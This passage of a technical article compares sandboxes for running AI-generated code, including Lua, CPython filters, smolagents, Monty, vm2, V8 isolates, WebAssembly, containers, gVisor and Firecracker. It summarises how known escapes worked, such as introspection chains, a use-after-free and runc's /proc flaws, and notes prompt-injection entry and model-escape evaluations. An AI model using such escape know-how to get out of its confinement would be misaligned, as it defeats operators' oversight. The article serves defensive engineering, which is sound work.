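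These checks are deterministic, but each one applies only to a single operation, so a loop that adds small entries to a table one at a time passes them all and can still fill the machine's memory.

An instruction budget doesn't adequately limit memory use, which can grow much faster than the instruction count. A script that repeatedly joins a string to itself can grow it from one character to 256 MiB in 28 steps.

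### A worked example: Lua.ex's string limit and heap cap

To limit total memory, HexDocs recommends running each script in its own Erlang process. This is a lightweight unit inside the Erlang virtual machine, which can kill it without stopping the rest of the application. The example gives the process a heap cap of 8,000,000 words:

```text
heap cap:               8,000,000 words × 8 bytes       =  64,000,000 bytes
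default string limit:   256 × 1,048,576 bytes           = 268,435,456 bytes
```

A single string that Lua.ex permits can therefore be more than four times the size of the whole heap cap.

The cap does not reliably stop such a string, because Erlang checks memory use only during garbage collection. If a collection happens while the string is in use, Erlang kills the process. Otherwise, the script may finish normally, so the same script can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Erlang also stores large strings outside the process's heap and counts them toward the cap only if the host sets `include_shared_binaries: true`, which requires Erlang/OTP 27 or later.

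The guide advises setting the string limit "comfortably below" the heap cap, but its final example, under the heading "Putting it together", does not do this. The example limits call depth to 200 and the instruction budget to 10,000,000, then runs the script through `SafeLua.run`, a function from earlier in the guide that applies the 64 MB heap cap. It doesn't set `max_string_bytes`, so the string limit stays at its default of 256 MiB. A developer who copies the example gets the unpredictable behaviour that the guide warns about. Exceeding the heap cap may be harmless for one script on a large server. But an operator who plans for 100 scripts at a time would expect them to need at most 6.4 GB, and one large string in each could briefly take about 27 GB.

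Adding `max_string_bytes: 16 * 1024 * 1024`, a value the guide uses earlier, fixes the example. Lua.ex then rejects any string over 16 MiB, about a quarter of the heap cap. A script can still exceed the heap cap by keeping four such strings, so the cap is still needed.

### Limits on recursion

Recursion uses memory because the interpreter must store where each unfinished call should return. Lua.ex has no limit on call depth by default, so a function that keeps calling itself can crash the host. With `max_call_depth: 200`, the script gets a "stack overflow" error instead. The extra bookkeeping made deep recursion about 25% slower in the first release candidate with this limit.

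A depth limit doesn't always stop endless recursion. In standard Lua, when a function ends with `return f()`, the new call replaces the current one on the stack, so the function can repeat forever without getting deeper and an instruction budget has to stop it. Lua.ex lacks this optimisation, so its depth limit stops such functions, including legitimate ones that would run fine in standard Lua.

Native functions that call themselves need a separate limit because they use the C stack. The pattern-matching bug that Claude Mythos Preview found in standard Lua was a fault in such a limit.

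### Timeouts from outside the interpreter

A host needs a way to stop a script that is stuck in native code. Killing the thread that runs the interpreter is risky, because the thread may hold a lock or have left shared data half changed. A script is much easier to stop if the interpreter runs in a separate operating-system process, like the child process that sn0int uses to contain memory errors. The host can kill that process at almost any moment, and the operating system reclaims its memory.

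*Running Untrusted Python Code* shows a simple way to limit Python code that would work equally well for Lua. The parent process waits two seconds for the child, which runs under operating-system limits on processor time and virtual memory. The article also warns that code may write gigabytes of output before the time is up, so a parent that collects the output should cap its size too.

Erlang processes offer some of the same protection with less overhead. They work well for Lua.ex because its interpreter is ordinary Elixir code, which Erlang can interrupt. But if a host function calls a long-running C library, Erlang may have to wait for the call to return.

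#### Choosing a timeout

The timeout has to allow for slow tools. At 5 milliseconds per call, the refund script's 202 calls take 1.01 seconds, so the one-second timeout in HexDocs' example would kill it just before it finished. Puck's default timeout is 5 seconds. A limit on processor time can be much shorter than one on elapsed time, because processor time doesn't include waiting for a database.

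A timeout can also make it unclear what the script has done. If time runs out while `send_report` is waiting for the mail server, the report may still go out. If the model then receives only a timeout error and runs the script again, the team gets two copies. The host can prevent this by giving each report an identifier and ignoring repeats.

The error message matters because the model uses it to rewrite the script. HexDocs warns that a common way of stopping an Elixir task makes a timeout look like a memory failure. A model that receives the wrong message might shrink the script's tables and leave an endless loop in place.

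Some runtimes set one limit that a script can recover from reaching and another that it cannot. Pydantic's *resource limits* describes two such memory limits in Monty, an interpreter for untrusted Python code. A script that reaches the lower limit gets an error it can handle. If it reaches the higher limit, its whole worker process ends and Monty replaces it.

### Which limits need a separate process

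An interpreter can enforce exact limits on what it counts itself: loop iterations, calls, call depth, the size of each string and, with a capped allocator, the memory its own data occupies. It cannot guarantee a limit on elapsed time or on the memory of the whole process, because native functions can use time and memory that the interpreter does not track. Those limits require a separate process, which the host or the operating system can stop, or a container with its own quotas.

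For the refund script, a host might choose these settings:

| Limit | Setting | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Loop iterations and calls | 100,000 | interpreter |
| Call depth | 200 | interpreter |
| Largest string | 16 MiB | interpreter |
| Calls to `get_account` | 500 | host function |
| Calls to `send_report` | 1 | host function |
| Processor time | 2 seconds | operating system |
| Elapsed time | 30 seconds | parent process |
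| Total memory of the child process | 256 MB | operating system |

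## Python, JavaScript and WebAssembly compared with Lua

The Tactus developers chose Lua partly because they believe Python "can't be safely sandboxed". The record of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, supports this view. Developers have repeatedly tried to confine scripts inside it, and attackers have kept escaping. But in 2026 Pydantic, a company that makes Python tools, invited the public to break a new Python interpreter built for agent code. After one early defeat, the interpreter got through the second round without an escape. JavaScript sandboxes have an equally uneven record, although they all run the same language.

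### How an ordinary Python value leads to the host

If a host runs a Python version of the refund script in CPython and withholds `open`, `import` and `os`, the script can still reach nearly everything from the values it does have. As with Lua, the host's developer has to check what those values let the script reach.

Every Python value refers to its class, and every class refers to the classes it inherits from, leading back to a common ancestor called `object`. A script can list the descendants of `object` and so find almost any class loaded in the process. The functions in those classes refer to the global variables of the modules that define them, and those variables often include modules that can open files or start programs. A script that holds only a number can therefore reach the operating system through documented features of the language.

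Python has these links to support introspection, which lets debuggers, test tools and web frameworks examine a running program. Lua keeps nearly all of its introspection in the `debug` library, which a host can leave out. In CPython the links are part of the values themselves, so a host can only try to block the attributes that expose them, one at a time.

### Three years of pysandbox

Victor Stinner, a CPython developer, spent three years trying to sandbox Python code. His library, pysandbox, ran untrusted code in a new, empty namespace inside the host's interpreter. According to *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011), it combined an allow-list for built-in functions with a deny-list for object attributes. He meant it to replace `rexec` and `Bastion`, two older sandboxing modules that a colleague who signs as Nick calls "long dead".

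In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) writes that three months after the first release of his Python sandbox, somebody found a script could edit the dictionary of built-in functions and so tamper with the sandbox's own code. He blocked the usual ways of editing a dictionary, but somebody found another. He later removed the timeout because it could not interrupt long-running C functions. Lua's count hooks have the same weakness.

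In 2013 a security challenge exposed two more holes in less than a day. One let a script read files it had no permission to open by using the function that compiles source code, because Python prints the offending line when it reports a syntax error. The other used an error's traceback, which refers to the function calls in progress, including those of the trusted code. Through these calls a script could reach the host's global variables.

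The first of these convinced Stinner that the design was wrong. He had withheld `open`, but an unrelated function could still read files. To trust such a sandbox, a reviewer would have to check all of CPython, and two of its source directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C. By then the protections had also made pysandbox nearly useless, because scripts could not delete an entry from a dictionary and the host could not pass in its own objects. Stinner concluded that the whole Python process should run inside an external sandbox.

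PyPy, another Python implementation, offers a version of that design. A trusted program starts a special PyPy subprocess that performs no input or output of its own. The subprocess sends each request through a pipe to the trusted program, which decides what to allow.

The developers who replied to Stinner also discussed whether the fault lay in Python itself or only in CPython. Glenn Linderman, quoted by Coghlan (2013) in *The pysandbox project is broken*, pointed out that a different implementation would help only if CPython was at fault. If the language was at fault, a sandbox would need a new language or a restricted subset of Python. D'Aprano (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, asked whether somebody should write an independent Python compiler designed for sandboxing from the beginning. Nobody had a strong commercial reason to try until agents provided one about a decade later.

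### Checking code before it runs

Other developers kept the standard interpreter and tried to reject dangerous programs before running them. For example, the automation service n8n lets users put JavaScript and Python in their workflows. It parses the code into a syntax tree, a structured description of the program, and checks the tree for forbidden operations.

In January 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed an escape from each of n8n's two language sandboxes. Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, notes that n8n had already strengthened both after earlier disclosures. The JavaScript flaw, CVE-2026-1470, has a severity score of 9.9. According to SecurityWeek, n8n's parser still accepted a deprecated JavaScript statement that the checks did not handle properly.

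The Python flaw, CVE-2026-0863, has a score of 8.5 and involves string formatting and exception handling, according to JFrog's *JFSA-2026-001651077* (2026). Python's formatting functions can read object attributes named inside a string, so a checker that searches the syntax tree for attribute access may miss them. Lupa's attribute filter failed for much the same reason in CVE-2026-34444.

When n8n runs Python in its "Internal" mode, the flaw can let an attacker take over the whole n8n installation. The fixed releases are 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical and High Severity n8n Sandbox Flaws Allow RCE* reports that an attacker needs permission to create or modify workflows. This requirement reduces the risk somewhat for a company with a few trusted workflow authors, but a platform that runs model-written workflows gives every author this permission.

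#### smolagents and its changing promises

Hugging Face's smolagents is a library for agents that write their actions as Python. According to the *smolagents documentation*, its local executor walks through the syntax tree and carries out each operation itself instead of passing the program to the ordinary Python interpreter. The executor also limits imports to an approved list.

However, the executor is itself a Python program, and the values it handles are ordinary Python objects with all their links. Every operation that might follow a link needs a check, and people have kept finding ones that lacked it:

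- NVD's *CVE-2025-5120* describes an escape from version 1.14.0 through modules and functions on the approved list. According to GitLab, version 1.17.0 fixed it.
- OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes a second escape, in September 2025. The executor did not fully check the double-underscore attributes that hold many of Python's introspection links.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) reports in March 2026 that the fix for the second escape was incomplete. The gap was in the code that evaluates function calls, `with` statements and assignments such as `x += 1`.

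OSV notes that the second attack requires a prompt injection, which is little comfort for an agent that reads customers' tickets.

Hugging Face has become more cautious in describing the security of its Python interpreter. An older page, *Secure code execution*, describes the interpreter as "designed for security", though not watertight, and says its developers had never seen it damage a system. The current reference, *Python code executors*, correctly states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs anyone with untrusted code to a remote executor, such as one in Docker or a cloud sandbox.

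An operator can also weaken a bug-free executor by approving more imports. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI agents* warns against doing this to let a model write more flexible code. It recommends limiting the generated Python to tool calls, logic, arithmetic and text, and writing a constrained tool for anything that needs a service or a database. A script limited this way has about as much access as the refund script has in Lua.

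### Monty, a new interpreter for a subset of Python

Monty is close to what D'Aprano suggested. Pydantic wrote it in Rust, and it runs a subset of Python on its own virtual machine, with "no CPython, no FFI, no C dependencies", according to docs.rs' *monty 0.0.21*. A host could run a Python version of the refund script like this:

```python
with Monty() as pool:
    with pool.checkout() as session:
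        count = session.feed_run(script, external_lookup={
            "search_tickets": search_tickets,
            "get_account": get_account,
            "send_report": send_report,
        })
```

This is the same idea as the Lua environment built earlier. When the script calls `get_account`, Monty pauses it and passes the function's name and arguments to the host. The host runs the function, and Monty resumes the script with the result.

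According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, a script running in Monty with no host functions and no shared directories cannot read a file, open a network connection or start a process, because the interpreter has no instruction for doing so. By default, the script gets only the time and some random data from the machine. Pydantic calls Monty a language-level sandbox and does not claim that it provides a container or virtual machine. Pydantic also warns that Monty cannot guarantee that the host functions are safe.

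Monty handles the host's Python objects more strictly than Lupa does. To expose an object, a developer must wrap it and list the attributes and methods the script may use, and both lists are empty by default. If a permitted method returns another object, the call fails unless the developer has also chosen a policy for that object. A script therefore cannot use one exposed object to reach another that the developer has not permitted.

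#### Two days to the first escape

In April 2026 Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret from a server protected only by Monty. *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) reports that the server received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 addresses, and that someone obtained the secret in less than 48 hours.

The attack did not use introspection. It combined two bugs in the interpreter:

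1. Monty's garbage collector works out which objects are still in use by starting from a set of known roots. A list that was being sorted was missing from that set, so the collector could free it too early.
2. A section of code marked `unsafe`, where Rust's compiler does not enforce memory safety, assumed that this could never happen. It went on using the memory after the attacker had filled it with something else.

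This is a use-after-free, like the 2025 Redis flaw. Hewitt explains that without the faulty `unsafe` code, the collector's bug would probably have caused a crash or a wrong result instead of an escape. So Rust narrowed the problem to a small amount of code, which the developers got wrong. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug by adding the missing objects to the collector's roots.

Hewitt credits Monty's design for the fact that over a million attacks found only one such issue. But the number of requests is weak evidence of the attackers' skill, and one skilled attacker was enough to find the issue. Colvin (2026) is more careful in *Hack Monty 2*, saying that 1.5 million requests do not cover the whole attack surface.

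The embedding also contained a mistake. Pydantic reports that participants were able to write a fake secret to the path of the real one, and that others found the fake and thought they had won. The cause was a confusing file-access interface, which its own author had misused when he built the contest server.

#### What changed after the contest

The second round opened on 30 May with a prize of $10,000. Nobody escaped, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*. This is better evidence than most sandboxes have, but it is weak evidence about crashes and excessive use of memory and processor time, which the prize did not cover.

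Pydantic also changed Monty's Python and JavaScript packages for servers to run each script in a separate worker process that starts with no environment variables, so a memory error exposes the worker instead of the application. Prefect, which uses Monty in its own agent software and helped pay for the second round, had warned that a sandbox escape is "a host compromise" when the interpreter is embedded in an application.

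By default, Monty replaces a worker after 1,000 sessions, so a script that takes over a worker could watch the sessions that follow. Pydantic advises lowering this limit to one session when customers do not trust each other. It also tells hosts to discard a session after a memory or time limit stops it, because the interpreter's data may be inconsistent.

A third round ran in August 2026, this time against Monty as a remote service. Pydantic's *Hack Monty* states that the service adds time and capacity limits but no second sandbox. Pydantic planned a stable version 1 after that round. Version 0.0.21 was still labelled experimental and "not ready for prime time".

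### JavaScript inside the host's own engine

Untrusted code usually escapes a JavaScript sandbox through functions. Every function gives access to a constructor that can compile new code, and that code runs with the global variables of the environment the constructor came from. A script that obtains a single function or object belonging to the host can therefore often reach the host's globals. In Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, those globals give access to functions that start other programs.

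Node's built-in `vm` module gives a script its own global variables but runs it in the same engine as the host, and objects can pass freely between the two. Node's documentation warns that `vm` is not a security mechanism and should not be used to run untrusted code. The module is still supported and works for its intended purpose of giving tests or templates a clean set of globals.

The vm2 library is meant to add the missing barrier. It wraps each object that crosses between the script and the host in a proxy, which intercepts every read, write and call on that object. The barrier fails if even one host object reaches the script without a proxy.

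The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert* lists seven escapes from 2022 and 2023, after which vm2's maintainer announced the end of the project. He revived it in late 2025. In January 2026 he had to fix another escape, in which scripts got around vm2's filter on the callbacks of promises (JavaScript's objects for results that arrive later), as heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reports. Advisories for 13 more vulnerabilities followed in May, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Three of them show how varied the failures are:

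- In CVE-2026-43997, scripts could obtain the host's own `Object`, one of JavaScript's basic built-ins. GCVE's *CVE-2026-43997* gives 3.11.0 as the fixed version.
- In CVE-2026-44007, a host could forbid a script to load any modules and also allow it to create sandboxes of its own. Sinha (2026), in *vm2*, explains that the script could then load vm2 itself and create an inner sandbox without the outer one's restrictions. Version 3.11.1 refuses that combination of settings.
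- GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) describes a full escape that affects only Node 25. It depends on the way that version handles exceptions in WebAssembly code.

An operator could have reviewed vm2 carefully, left it unchanged, and still become vulnerable by upgrading Node. Luau's developers avoid this problem because they control both the language and its sandbox.

vm2 is maintained again, and anyone who still uses it should install the latest release. But with this record it should not be the only thing between a model's code and a server.

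#### Isolates

V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node, can run many isolates in one process. Each isolate has its own globals and its own memory for JavaScript values. A script in one isolate cannot hold a reference to an object in another, so isolates exchange messages or copies instead of wrapping every object.

Cloudflare runs its customers' code in isolates. Its code mode converts an agent's tools into a TypeScript interface, and the model writes a program against that interface. The program runs in a fresh isolate with no general network access. It can reach only the services that the developer has connected to it, and the credentials for those services stay outside the isolate.

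A script that exploits a memory error in V8 can break out of its isolate. V8 is a large C++ program with several just-in-time compilers, and attackers have used flaws in it against Chrome users many times. Cloudflare therefore surrounds its isolates with further defences. Its open-source runtime, workerd, does not include those defences, and Cloudflare warns that workerd alone is not a hardened sandbox and that possibly malicious code needs a virtual machine or similar protection around it. Isolates in one process can also leak information through timing.

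#### Hardened JavaScript

Hardened JavaScript, which Miller helped design, applies his object-capability rules to the existing language. A host first calls `lockdown()`, which freezes the built-in objects that all scripts share. Freezing them closes the channel that Maffeis and colleagues found between Facebook's applications, and serves the same purpose as Luau's read-only tables. `lockdown()` also disables the constructors that compile code in the global environment. The host then creates a compartment, which has its own global object containing only what the host puts there.

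Hardened JavaScript is not part of the JavaScript standard, so most hosts load it as a library called `ses`. In 2023 its maintainers fixed CVE-2023-39532, which let a script load modules with the host's permissions. The library searches a script's text for the expression that loads a module, but it treated one form of that expression as a harmless property name. The failure at n8n was similar, although Hardened JavaScript relies much less on its text search because its built-ins are frozen.

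A Hardened JavaScript compartment shares a thread and memory with the host, so an endless loop in a script stops the host too. The script can also modify any object the host passes in, unless the host hardens it first. Hardened JavaScript works well for dividing authority between parts of an application, but model-written code also needs a separate process to limit its running time and memory.

### How WebAssembly confines a program

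WebAssembly is a format for compiled code that browsers and standalone runtimes can execute. It is not a language that people or models normally write. A host can compile the standard Lua interpreter, C code and all, into a WebAssembly module and run the scripts inside that. Four mechanisms keep such a module confined:

1. **Validation.** Before the module runs, the runtime checks that every instruction receives values of the right type and that every jump leads to a permitted place. Lua's own bytecode gets no comparable check.
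2. **Linear memory.** The module stores its data in one continuous block of bytes, and its addresses are positions in that block. It has no way to express an address outside it.
3. **Typed calls.** A C program often calls a function through an address stored in memory, which an attacker may overwrite. A WebAssembly module stores a position in a table instead, and the runtime checks that the position exists and that the function there has the expected type. Machine code and return addresses are kept outside linear memory, where the module cannot change them.
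4. **Explicit imports.** A module can affect the outside world only through the functions, memories and other items that it names as imports and the host supplies.

The runtime applies one rule to each access to linear memory:

```text
address + offset + width  ≤  size of the memory
```

If a WebAssembly module with 1 MiB of memory (1,048,576 bytes) tries to read four bytes at position 1,048,573, the runtime stops it because the read would extend one byte past the end of the memory. To save time, many runtimes reserve a large range of addresses around the memory and rely on the processor to detect any access to that range.

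The top of a Lua interpreter's module might look like this:

```wasm
(module
  (import "host" "get_account"
    (func $get_account (param i32 i32 i32 i32) (result i32)))
  (memory 16 1024)
  ...)
```

The four parameters are integers that give the position and length of the account number and the position and size of a buffer for the answer. The function returns the answer's length. No object crosses the boundary, so the host cannot pass a live database connection by accident. The memory starts at 1 MiB (16 pages of 64 KiB) and can grow to 64 MiB.

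### Lua or Python compiled to WebAssembly

If the interpreter in this module had the use-after-free that Redis fixed in 2025, a script that triggered it could corrupt any Lua value and take over the interpreter. It still couldn't read the database password, which is in the host's memory, outside the module. The attacker could reach the host only through the imports, `get_account` and `send_report`, but could call them with any arguments, so the host has to check those arguments itself, as it would with a child process.

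The module also makes limits easier to enforce. A count hook cannot interrupt `string.find`, but in the module that function is WebAssembly code, like the rest of the interpreter. Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, can count the instructions a module executes or stop it when a deadline passes, even in the middle of a pattern match. The maximum memory size covers the whole interpreter, including memory that isn't allocated through Lua's allocator. Time spent inside an imported host function still needs its own limit.

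A platform can give each customer a separate WebAssembly module, so that customers' scripts share neither a string metatable nor an address space they can access. Separate Lua states in one process do not provide both kinds of separation.

Lua's error handling uses a C feature that jumps out of several function calls at once, so a WebAssembly module containing Lua needs a runtime with exception support or a substitute for that feature. The bridge between the host and the module has to copy every string in and out. The code also runs more slowly than native code, though the difference is hardly noticeable in a script that spends a second waiting for a database.

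#### When the runtime fails

These guarantees depend on the runtime translating the module correctly. In March 2023 Wasmtime's developers disclosed CVE-2023-26489, a bug in its compiler. On x86-64 processors the compiler miscalculated some addresses, so a module could read and write memory up to about 34 GB from the start of its own memory, well beyond the protected range. That memory might belong to another customer's module. The bug had a severity score of 9.9, and the developers fixed it in versions 4.0.1, 5.0.1 and 6.0.1.

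Wasmtime could have this bug even if its Rust code were entirely memory-safe, because the error was in the machine code it generated. LuaJIT has the same weakness, but an attacker who starts from a Lua script running inside Wasmtime needs two bugs, one in the Lua interpreter to gain control of the WebAssembly module and one in Wasmtime to escape from it. If the host accepts WebAssembly modules directly from untrusted users, an attacker needs only the Wasmtime bug.

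#### When the bridge gives everything away

A host can also undo the protection through what it lets the module call. Pydantic's earlier tool for agents, mcp-run-python, ran Pyodide, a version of CPython compiled to WebAssembly, inside the JavaScript runtime Deno. Vulners' *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) records that a lack of isolation let scripts take over the server that offered the tool. *CNNVD-202602-1352 Information* (2026) attributes this to the Python code not being isolated from the JavaScript code around it.

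This did not require any memory check to fail. Pyodide lets Python programs use JavaScript objects, which is convenient in a web page, where both usually come from the same author. On a server for untrusted scripts, this access put the script on the same side of the boundary as the code meant to control it. Lupa has the same problem with Python as the host language, because it lets Lua programs use Python objects.

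Monty can run in WebAssembly too. Willison (2026) got it working there in February and called the result "a sandbox-in-a-sandbox" in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*. Pydantic now provides a WebAssembly build, but warns that a JavaScript engine crash or a process-wide memory shortage can still affect the host.

#### Start-up time

Pydantic's *Monty* compares how long several sandboxes take to start and run ten commands. Monty took 1.2 milliseconds, Python under Wasmtime about 200, and Pyodide in Deno about 2,700. The comparison favours Monty because its time is for a worker that the application had already started, while the others started from nothing. Monty also kept its state between commands, while the others had to repeat all earlier commands each time.

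The refund script's 202 tool calls take about a second, so the 16 milliseconds that Pydantic measured for a new Wasmtime sandbox would make little difference. Pyodide's nearly three seconds would be noticeable unless the host starts it in advance. A Lua interpreter is much smaller than CPython and should start faster than either Python build under WebAssembly.

### The runtimes side by side

| Runtime | Paths from ordinary values to the host | Implementation | Record of escapes | Fitness for model-written code |
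|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Lua with an allow-list | none, if the host functions return plain copies | C | incomplete deny-list in Debian's Redis package; memory errors, including Redis in 2025 | good for tool calls, in a separate process |
| CPython with filters | many, through every object's class | C | repeated, from pysandbox to n8n | unfit without an outer sandbox |
| smolagents local executor | many, with a check at each operation | Python | at least two, one with an incomplete fix | only with a remote executor |
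| Monty | none by default | Rust | one in April 2026, none in the next contest | promising, but new and limited to a subset of Python |
| Node `vm` | many, through functions and constructors | C++ | offers no security boundary to escape | unfit |
| vm2 | any host object that lacks a proxy | JavaScript | repeated, from 2022 to 2026 | unfit as the only barrier |
| V8 isolates | none, apart from connected services | C++ | recurring memory errors in V8 | good with further layers, as at Cloudflare |
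| Hardened JavaScript | none, if the host hardens what it passes in | JavaScript, on an existing engine | a module-loading flaw in 2023 | good for dividing authority, but needs outside limits |
| Lua or Python in Wasmtime | only the imports | Rust, around a C interpreter | compiler bug in 2023 | good, if the imports are narrow |

In the rows with the worst records (pysandbox, n8n's Python runner, smolagents and vm2), the script's values are the host language's own objects, and the script runs on the same engine as the host or its runner. The sandbox therefore has to find and cut every link between those objects. In a restricted Lua state, Monty, an isolate or a WebAssembly module, the script's values are of a different kind from the host's or are kept in a different place, so a link to the host exists only if somebody builds one.

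### Language or embedding

A Python interpreter can be designed more safely than CPython. Monty runs Python code, and the only escape found in its contests came from a kind of memory error that standard Lua also has. Design matters in JavaScript too, since vm2 and Cloudflare's isolates both run JavaScript on the same engine with very different results. n8n's checks failed in both Python and JavaScript, which suggests that the method was more to blame than either language.

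Lua can also lose its advantage. If a host embeds it through Lupa with the default options, scripts can access Python objects, which brings in most of CPython's problems. Debian's packagers also undid Lua's advantage by exposing a single global variable to scripts.

Much of the difference comes from the embedding, but the language still affects how much work a safe embedding takes. A developer can restrict the ordinary Lua interpreter with about ten lines of code, because Lua keeps its system access in a few tables and its introspection mostly in one library. Nobody has managed that with ordinary CPython. Pydantic had to write a new interpreter that leaves out parts of the language. Linderman thought a flaw in the language would require this kind of restricted subset.

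The Tactus developers' claim therefore holds for the Python that most people have installed, but not for Python in general. In 2013 a developer who wanted to confine scripts inside an application had good reason to choose Lua over Python, but in 2026 the choice is closer. Lua has the longer record and the simpler interpreter, while Monty has stricter defaults for passing in objects, a Rust implementation, and a language that models write better. Monty has had less than a year of public testing, so a platform that runs strangers' workflows has reason to put a second boundary around it.

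## Containers and virtual machines compared with a language sandbox

A second boundary around an interpreter usually comes from the operating system or a virtual machine. Containers and virtual machines can also replace the language sandbox, because they confine a whole process regardless of the language it runs. An agent inside one can use a shell, compiled programs and Python packages. But the host then controls files, memory and network connections instead of individual tool calls, and a container or virtual machine usually takes longer to start than a language sandbox.

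### Which kernel answers the program

An agent's Python program cannot read a file such as `/workspace/orders.csv` directly from disk. It has to request the data from a kernel through a system call. Containers, gVisor and microVMs differ mainly in which kernel handles that call.

#### The host's kernel, in a container

A container's processes run directly on the host's kernel, which restricts them in three ways:

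- Namespaces give the processes their own view of the system. `/workspace` may be the only directory of the host's disk that they can see, and other namespaces hide the host's processes and network interfaces.
- Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the processes can use, and how many processes can exist.
- A system-call filter rejects certain requests. According to Anthropic, Docker's default filter blocks about 44 system calls, out of more than 300 in Linux.

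When the program requests the file, the filter allows the request. The host's kernel then looks up the path in the container's namespace, checks the file's permissions and returns the contents. Code can escape the container if this shared kernel has a flaw, if the program that sets up the container has a mistake, or if an operator grants too much access.

Some tools apply the same kernel features to a single process without building a container. *Sandlock* combines a system-call filter with Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which files and network ports a process can use. Sandlock needs no administrator rights or disk image. Its developers exclude kernel flaws from its threat model and recommend a microVM when hostile customers share a machine.

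Coding agents need a shell, so they often rely on sandboxes of this kind. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, found that Claude Code had an optional one in July 2026 and that Gemini CLI supported several. OpenCode had no sandbox and relied on permission rules.

#### gVisor's own kernel

gVisor handles system calls in a program called Sentry, which does much of a kernel's work, such as tracking open files and memory. gVisor still has to make a few system calls to the host to supply the contents of `orders.csv`.

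Sentry runs as an ordinary process, and a filter limits the system calls it can make. To escape to the host, hostile code that takes over Sentry must therefore also exploit a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that Sentry can reach, unless the operator has given the sandbox something that lets the code escape without one.

#### A guest kernel, in a microVM

When a program in a microVM reads a file, its system call goes to the virtual machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel. The guest kernel finds the file on a virtual disk and requests its blocks. Firecracker, an ordinary process on the host, reads those blocks from a disk image. The processor keeps the guest from addressing the host's memory.

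To escape a Firecracker virtual machine, hostile code normally has to take over the guest kernel and then exploit a flaw on the host's side, either in the virtual devices that Firecracker provides or in KVM, the part of Linux that acts as the hypervisor. A flaw in KVM exposes the host's kernel directly. A flaw in a virtual device gives the attacker control of the Firecracker process, which a careful operator also confines with namespaces and a system-call filter.

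*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM. Its developers chose Firecracker because it emulates few devices, which leaves less code to attack, and because the host can choose exactly which communication channels the guest gets. Firecracker has still had at least one memory error, the out-of-bounds write mentioned earlier.

### The runc flaws of November 2025

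Docker, Podman and Kubernetes normally start containers through a program called runc. On 5 November 2025 its maintainers disclosed three flaws that could let code escape a container completely. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that all three bypassed runc's restrictions on writing to files in `/proc`.

Linux presents many of its settings as files in that directory. Some of them affect the whole machine even when a program changes them from inside a container, so runc has to block access to them. In each case runc relied on a file that the container's creator could replace:

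| Flaw | What runc wrongly assumed |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | the null device that it places over sensitive files is the real one |
| CVE-2025-52565 | the terminal that it attaches as the container's console is the real one |
| CVE-2025-52881 | the file to which it writes a security label is the right one, provided that it is somewhere in `/proc` |

An attacker who broke one of these assumptions could crash the host or run code on it with full privileges. On Kubernetes, the attacker might then control every other container on the machine and go on to compromise the whole cluster, according to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025).

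The third flaw came from an incomplete fix for a related 2019 flaw. The maintainers had made runc check that the file was in `/proc`, but not that it was the correct file. They knew this check was inadequate and had said so at conferences, but somebody disclosed the flaw before they finished a better fix.

The fix is in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, and it took more than 20 patches because it changed how runc looks up paths. The new code uses `openat2`, the system call recommended earlier for a safe `read_file`. An `openat2` lookup can fail when another program renames a file at the same moment. In Sarai's tests under extreme load, up to about 3% of operations still failed after 32 attempts, so the final releases allow more attempts. A host function that uses `openat2` should also retry.

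All three attacks require a container with custom mounts, which an attacker can specify in a malicious image or in a Dockerfile, the file of instructions for building an image. A platform was therefore exposed if it let agents write and build Dockerfiles, but not if it ran every script in an image that the platform itself supplied.

Each flaw has a severity score of 7.3, but Sarai says the scores cover runc alone and would probably be much higher for Docker or Kubernetes. Operators could have blocked most of the dangerous writes by running containers without root privileges on the host. The developers of LXC, another container system, regard containers that have those privileges as fundamentally insecure and don't treat escapes from them as security flaws.

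### Testing a sandbox's configuration

Code may also escape a well-built sandbox that is badly configured. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) has 51 Python tests for such mistakes. Nineteen check whether code can collect information about the system and its files, 17 check whether it can change files or permissions, and 15 check whether it can contact outside services or cause damage.

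The tests ran on one installation of Dyff, a platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in gVisor as an ordinary user, with limits on time and resources. It blocks all network traffic except to a few addresses that Kubernetes needs.

| What the code tried | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|
| contact websites, mail servers, messaging services or cloud storage | denied |
| gain root access, damage system files or shut the machine down | denied |
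| list the system's users and other processes | denied |
| write files | possible only in `/tmp` and `/proc` |
| read environment variables | allowed |

The environment variables included keys, IP addresses and hashes. Any code in the sandbox could read these values because the platform's own configuration had put them there, not because gVisor had failed. The finding led the team to review which of the variables the container needed.

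On a research laptop with no sandbox, every attempt to contact outside services succeeded, and so did the forced shutdown. Rabin and colleagues observe that some researchers do run model-written code directly on their laptops. They also cite an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges.

The tests provide little evidence about whether a determined attacker could escape from gVisor, because none of them exploits a flaw in gVisor or a kernel. For the more dangerous actions, Rabin and colleagues checked permissions or tried a harmless substitute, and inferred what would have happened. Other evaluations test whether a model can find its own way out of a container, so their results depend on the model's skill as well as the container's strength.

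The method also suits a Lua sandbox. After each upgrade, a host could run a script that tries to reach `io`, `os.execute`, `debug` and the string metatable, and refuse to start if any attempt succeeds. This test would have caught the `package` variable that Debian's packagers left behind.

### Start-up time and memory

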